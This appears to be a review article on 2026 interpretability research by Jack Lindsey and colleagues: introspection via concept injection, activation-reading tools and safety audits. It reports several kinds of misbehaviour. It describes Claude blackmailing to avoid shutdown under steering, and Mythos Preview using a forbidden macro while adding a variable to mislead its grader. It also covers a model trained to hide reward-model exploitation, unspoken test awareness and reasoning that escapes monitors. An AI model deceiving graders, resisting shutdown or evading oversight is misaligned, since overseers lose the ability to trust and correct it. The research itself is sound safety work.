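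The current version covers seven models, with 500 training concepts and 121 new ones for testing. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2%, again without false positives. DeepSeek-7B detected only 50% on this larger test, so its earlier score depended partly on which concepts and strengths the test used.

The trained models detected vectors for new concepts, but not every new kind of vector. They detected vectors produced by other methods when these pointed in nearly the same direction as the training method's version, but almost never when the cosine similarity between the two was below about 0.3. Rivera and Africa conclude that the models learned to recognise a family of directions rather than acquiring a general sense that something was wrong. The ability to detect steering also did not protect the models from it. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B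 towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained model gave the wrong answer 39.6% of the time, against 14.1% before training.

Training of this kind shows that an injection leaves usable information in the activations and that a small model can learn to report it. It can't show that the model was already doing so before training, because the training may have created the link between the signal and the report. Rivera and Africa acknowledge this in the first version of their paper. They argue that the model met Lindsey's criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality, but they don't claim that it met the criterion of metacognitive representation, since it could be translating directions into nouns without registering anything about its own state.

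### Detecting that something is there, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, without any additional training. Excluding incoherent answers, Qwen claimed to detect between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither model gave any false positives, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

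The models were much worse at naming what they had detected. At the best layer, Qwen named the right concept in 13.9% of trials and Llama in 12.9%. Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday words, whatever the injected concept was. If a model had partial access to the injected thought, one would expect near misses, such as "trumpet" for "xylophone".

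The timing of the answers supports the same conclusion. In Qwen, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, after about 15 words when the researchers injected the concept at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. The claim to have detected something was often clear from the first word. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects an anomaly first and finds a word for it afterwards. On their account, the model names the right concept if the continuing injection has had enough time to push the text towards it, and otherwise falls back on a default like "apple".

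They tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but at middle and late layers it mentioned the injected concept far less often. They also replaced the model's prewritten "Ok" with the concept word. In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4, and naming gained more at every layer. These uneven effects are good evidence that detection and naming use different mechanisms.

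The content-agnostic account is close to Lindsey's own hypothesis of an anomaly detector that works separately from identification. They differ on how much a correct name shows about what Claude knew. Under the content-agnostic account, the name is a by-product of steering. Lindsey's 20% figure counts only trials with a correct name, so on this account it understates how often Claude detected something and overstates how much Claude knew about it.

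The evidence from wrong guesses has a weakness because Lederman and Mahowald told their automatic grader to be extremely lenient. It may have counted some near misses as correct, leaving unrelated guesses overrepresented among the wrong ones. The experiment with nine numbered concepts also poses a problem for their view, since the right answer was a number and the injection had already stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and in their data, information about the concept was highest under a prompt where detection was at chance.

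Even these large models were still biased towards answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Layer 30 was one of the layers where it did distinguish the two, but an injection there still led it to report 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed, in 16.3% of coherent answers, that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injection in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so there still seems to be a real effect at those layers, but it is smaller than the headline rates suggest.

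### From the injected vector to the answer

In his October paper, Lindsey speculated about circuits but did not trace any. Macar, Yang and colleagues traced one in an open model in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The two lead authors did the work through the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen as advisers. The team worked mainly on Google's Gemma3-27B, which has public transcoders, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected about 39% of the injections.

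The paper's abstract reports 0% false positives across diverse prompts. This holds for Lindsey's original prompt, a version that invites the model to discuss any concept it likes, and one that describes injections as rare. But both Gemma and Qwen3-235B produced false positives when the prompt did not mention injections or described them as being on the tip of the model's tongue.

The ability to tell injected trials from controls appeared only after post-training. Gemma's base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had occurred. To find the stage responsible, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, the false positive rate was still high. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over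 a rejected alternative, reduced the rate to near zero, and the model still detected some injections.

Macar and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned OLMo model themselves on 5,000 pairs of answers. After DPO, its detection rate was 14.4 points above its false-positive rate. When they trained it only to imitate the preferred answers, its detection rate was 13.5 points below its false-positive rate. Shuffling which answer counted as preferred removed almost all of the benefit of DPO, so the comparison between preferred and rejected answers seems to matter more than the preferred answers themselves. The subject of the answers mattered little. The researchers do not know why this kind of training produces a detector for injected thoughts.

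In Gemma, the path from the vector to the answer has two main stages. In the first, just after the injection and mostly around layer 38, a great many features become more active as the injection gets stronger. The researchers call them evidence carriers. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal text. Each contributes a little evidence that something is out of place.

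The evidence carriers suppress a second group of features in layers 45 to 61, called gates, that promote the answer "No". Gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injected vector grows in either direction, so a graph of their activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V. Gemma answers "No" by default, and an injection leads to a "Yes" by switching off the gates. This resembles the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

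The interventions support both stages. In injected trials, resetting the 200 strongest gate candidates to their values without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection led Gemma to claim to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. No small group of carriers had much effect by itself, and features that promote "Yes" had almost none.

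Resetting the gates impaired naming much less than detection. When the researchers started Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the reset reduced how often it named the right one only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection was also best when they injected the concept at middle layers, while naming improved towards the last layers. These results are consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's view that the two abilities are mostly separate. However, some evidence carriers are specific to a concept, so the path to detection is partly sensitive to content.

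The circuit is also hard to explain as a simple bias towards "yes". Suppose detection depended on a single direction $w$, with the model answering "yes" whenever an injected vector $v$ satisfied

$$w \cdot v > \theta$$

for some positive threshold $\theta$. Reversing the vector would reverse the sign of $w \cdot v$, so $v$ and $-v$ could never both trigger a "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. One direction does account for a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

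Gemma's normal answers also understate what it can detect. At a lower injection strength, removing a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from zero to 7.3%. The researchers also trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it at one layer, which raised detection of 100 other concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false positives. A single constant vector is far less able to create a new skill than the fine-tuning Rivera and Africa used, so this result is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

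Most of this analysis covers one model, and the role of attention is still unclear. Nobody has shown that Claude uses the same circuit.

### Whether detection counts as introspection

In a LessWrong post that Macar and colleagues discuss, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett warned that an injection can cause a true report without the model consulting its internal state. They regard Lindsey's detection question as the best existing safeguard against this.

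Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that concept injection gives the model something to report that is not in the prompt. But they argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than detection: the model must also represent one of its own representations, as in "my normal state has changed". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would be reliable, and its reports would depend on its internal state, but it would be only a simple alarm. Their requirement is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation, for which he had only indirect evidence.

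They also point out that in Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and should bring it up constantly. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 48.5% of these trials. It detected only 10.9% of real injections and had no false positives on ordinary controls.

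Gemma had only two options in that test, an injected thought or nothing. An instruction to obsess about sushi is arguably a planted thought. A fairer test added prompt manipulation as a third option, and the models still failed. Llama-3.1-70B had separated injections from ordinary controls well, but it performed near chance on the three-option test. With slightly different wording, it labelled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation.

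This is less damaging to Lindsey's result than it appears. With that wording, Llama also recognised only 28% of the manipulated prompts, a task that requires reading the text but not introspection. The main tests also used the layers where each model detected injections most accurately, all among the first eight. Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through Claude, and Gemma's circuit appeared after an injection at layer 37. It may well be harder for a model to distinguish an injection from a strange prompt when the injection enters almost as early as the prompt does. Nobody has run the three-way test on Claude.

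The circuit in Gemma is the best reply to the broader objection. It combines weak evidence from many directions and overrides a default answer, so it is more than a bias towards "yes" or an alarm that responds to the size of the intervention. But an elaborate enough alarm could work the same way, and nothing in the circuit clearly represents the model's state as its own. Macar and colleagues say it is hard to distinguish simulated introspection from real introspection, or even to define the difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use the more modest term "intervention reporting".

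Lederman and Mahowald defend the word "introspection" on other grounds. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald see a similar pattern in a model that detects an anomaly and then invents its content. They argue that if human introspection can work like that, a crude mechanism does not disqualify a model from introspecting. Singh and colleagues neither deny that weaker definitions exist nor claim that Lindsey used the strong one. Much of the dispute is therefore about how strong an ability the phrase "introspective awareness" should imply.

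Some of it can be tested experimentally. Singh and colleagues would consider the evidence stronger if the same internal signal also responded to other kinds of abnormal processing, and if the model used that signal for something besides answering the question, such as expressing less confidence. They would also want tests that separate an intervention from its usual side effects, for instance by making activations unusually large without injecting anything. Researchers could now try this on Gemma's gates by checking whether the gates switch off when the model enters an unusual state without any injection.

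## The 2026 move to model psychology and safety monitoring, and the mentoring of researchers

Asking a model what it notices has proved an unreliable way to learn about its internal state. In 2026, Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic published two tools that read this state from the model's activations, so researchers can compare it with what the model writes.

### The Model Psych team

Lindsey leads Model Psych, a group within Anthropic's interpretability team. His MATS profile lists four subjects: introspection, situational awareness (what a model represents about its own circumstances), personas (the characters it plays) and representations of emotion. The team also audits Anthropic's production models, checking their activations for signs of deception, manipulation or awareness of being tested.

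The 2026 Anthropic paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* investigated why language models sometimes act as though they have emotions. The researchers found patterns of activation in Claude that represent particular emotions and affect its behaviour. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, Claude became more likely to blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve. The pattern can have these effects whether or not Claude feels anything.

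Lindsey considers the characters a model plays human-like, but not the model itself. A language model learns from text full of people with motives and moods, so a character built from that text can have something that works like a mood, even if the network producing the character is nothing like a human.

The audits grew out of a problem with Anthropic's alignment tests. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The model might have either become better behaved or recognised the tests. To help find out which before the release, Lindsey's team steered the model against evaluation awareness by changing its activations so that it represented the situation less as a test.

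### Turning activations into text and back

That kind of steering requires researchers to know beforehand which representation to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) wanted a tool that would describe whatever an activation contains. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Lindsey is third from last of 20 authors and is not one of the three lead authors.

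The method uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which the researchers leave unchanged. They record an activation $x$ from its residual stream, about two thirds of the way through the network for the main Claude versions. The second copy, the activation verbalizer, receives this vector in a place where a word would normally go and writes a short explanation $z$. The third copy, the activation reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared error:

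$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2\right]}$$

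Always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The explanations thus started out as one Claude model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

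A good score does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, even if it is false or unreadable. The two copies could, for example, develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled while the score rose. The finished versions showed little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

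False statements are a bigger problem. An explanation for the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. Claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to check than claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that was never in the activation.

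Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their general themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and test important ones by other means. They ran one such test with the couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, where the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at the line break. This worked about half the time, and one edited line ended in "a ferocious mouse". The result is good evidence that a much newer Claude model also plans this rhyme, though the test used the same couplet as before.

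### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In the transcript the researchers published, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

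To measure how common test awareness was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a response as test-aware if an automatic grader found a reference to being tested in at least one of the 50 explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced a suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations with users. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

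Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness raised or lowered it. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it the same, though some of these differences were within the noise. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but the percentages are only useful for comparisons. Because a positive result on any one of 50 sampled tokens counts, sampling 20 or 200 would change the rate. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was in a test. The results also don't establish that the awareness changed how Opus 4.6 behaved, and recognising a famous set of programming problems may be harmless.

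Other audit findings led researchers to causes they could confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to search for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

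Claude Mythos Preview produced a more worrying example during training. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead the grader, a motive which did not appear in the model's output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested natural language autoencoders on a model whose hidden motive was already known. Researchers on an earlier project had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws it believed existed in the models that score AI answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used the autoencoders, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

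The amount of compute required is another obstacle, since the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the verbalizer on every token of a long transcript, or to use it for large-scale monitoring while a model trains.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a simpler tool that produces a list of words instead of prose. Lindsey had a larger part in this paper. Ruiqi Liang's slides on it (2026) reproduce the author list, which places Lindsey last of 16 and marks him as one of three core contributors.

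The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, improves on the logit lens, which assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every layer. That assumption fails in earlier layers. The J-lens estimates how each layer's directions translate into those of the last layer. Suppose researchers nudge the residual stream $x^{\ell}_t$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The nudge will slightly change the final-layer stream at that position and at every later position $t'$. A table of all these small effects is called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers compute it at many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

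$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then proceed as with the logit lens:

$$\text{lens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_{\ell}\, x^{\ell})\right)$$

The top few tokens are the readout. Averaging across texts is the important step: if a direction raises the score for "lightning" by 2 in one text and lowers it by 2 in another, the effects cancel out, whereas a small increase in almost every text remains in the average. The lens therefore picks out concepts the model is generally in a position to mention, even if it isn't about to mention them.

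For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. Neither number appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly".

### The part of a concept that Claude can report

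Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, and only about 25 of these are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these vectors. Their main experiment tested whether the J-space has a special role in what the model can report.

They first asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model output "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector and changed nothing else, the model output "Rugby".

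The researchers then made concept vectors using the method from Lindsey's 2025 study, and split each one into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. The J-space part moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

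The lens selects directions by their effect on output words, which explains some of this advantage. Their role in silent reasoning is more surprising. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

Gurnee and colleagues also returned to Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. They wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answer, including a claim to have detected a thought, and looked at which concept the model would name. With nothing injected, the most likely answer was "elephant", and the lens showed "elephant" in the activations while the model was still reading the question. When they injected J-lens vectors for other concepts into the question, the model named the injected concept in most trials. Because the prewritten text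 already claimed a detection, the experiment tests only whether the model can name the concept. It also suggests that a model's default guess, like the "apple" that Qwen and Llama kept naming, may come from its own earlier activations.

Post-training changes the contents of the J-space. In the post-trained model, reactions that belong to the assistant character, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear while the model is still reading the user's message. When the model plays someone other than Claude, the lens detects "fictional". These results fit Lindsey's emphasis on characters because they show that the character affects how the model processes a message as well as how it words the reply.

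The lens is also useful in safety work. In alignment tests it revealed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that were not explicit in the model's output. It sometimes also revealed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test. Removing the representations of "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour that the test had otherwise missed. In this respect the evidence is stronger than for Opus 4.6, because it links awareness of a test to a change in behaviour.

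### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes. A person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

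The J-space has similar functions. Claude can report its contents, change them on instruction and reason with them, and different parts of the network can use the same content for different tasks. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space is also selective, never accounting for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

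Its structure is much less like the theory. In the brain, the workspace depends on recurrent loops, in which signals travel back to the areas they came from. The broadcast that Gurnee and colleagues describe happens in a single pass from the first layer to the last. A transformer also has no obvious equivalent of the separate processors that compete to enter the workspace. In the brain, entry is thought to involve a sudden "ignition", but it is unclear whether anything comparable happens in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues raise all of these differences.

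Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses from outside experts. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in May and June 2026, and the team changed its report partly in response, so their commentary is closer to a peer review than to an independent replication.

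The paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has such experience. The functional evidence is good enough to make "workspace" a useful name for these representations, but it supports only a claim about access to information.

The lens itself can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy values. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights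 that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses a better way of calculating the effects, taken from another project called the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the old one. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the post like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

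### The priorities update of December 2026

Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The attribution graphs of 2025 were part of that effort. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

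One reason is that developers may lose their easiest way of monitoring models, which is to read what they write. Many models reason in text before answering, and this text has helped developers catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A harmless transcript is weaker evidence of a harmless model when the model can reason silently, though this ability does not mean that the model is hiding anything. Lindsey therefore wants to improve and deploy "white-box" monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly.

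The other main reason is that models have misbehaved outside artificial tests. Lindsey writes that AI systems, including Claude, have used cyber exploits against real targets and have tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. His team has helped investigate such incidents, including one during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 2026 on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation led to its decision.

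The plan still includes basic research on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. Lindsey also connects this work to safety, because developers need to predict how a training method will affect a model's alignment.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues described it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter directly for safety and measuring progress on them. Two of the leading interpretability teams have now given up full reverse-engineering as their main goal.

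The new tools do not yet meet the need Lindsey describes. Natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on everything a model does. The J-lens takes far less, since it needs only one matrix per layer, but it gives isolated words that someone must interpret. Both also favour information that a model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe it, even though other methods could detect it in the activations. Breaking a network down into parts might catch what these tools miss, which is a reason to continue some of the older research.

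### MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Lindsey mentors new researchers through two programmes. One is MATS, an independent programme that matches fellows with mentors from many organisations. MATS lists him as one of 11 mentors in a shared Anthropic stream, rather than under his own stream on model biology or introspection. Applicants submit a single application for all 11 mentors.

The stream takes place in the San Francisco Bay Area and starts with a session in which mentors pitch projects, though fellows can also pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try out ideas before they submit their preferences, and projects are assigned from the second week. A mentor who pitches a project becomes its main mentor, and other mentors can join as co-supervisors. Besides interpretability, the stream's topics include control of untrustworthy models, supervision of systems more capable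 than their overseers, security and model welfare. The stream looks for people who can run many experiments quickly. According to MATS, fellows often receive funding and mentoring after the programme to finish their project, and they usually become first or joint first author of a paper.

Macar and Yang's study of Gemma came from Anthropic's own Fellows Program, not from MATS. Fraser-Taliente's original autoencoder method and the J++ lens also came from the Fellows Program. Kola Ayonrinde led the J++ lens project and wrote it up with Lindsey.
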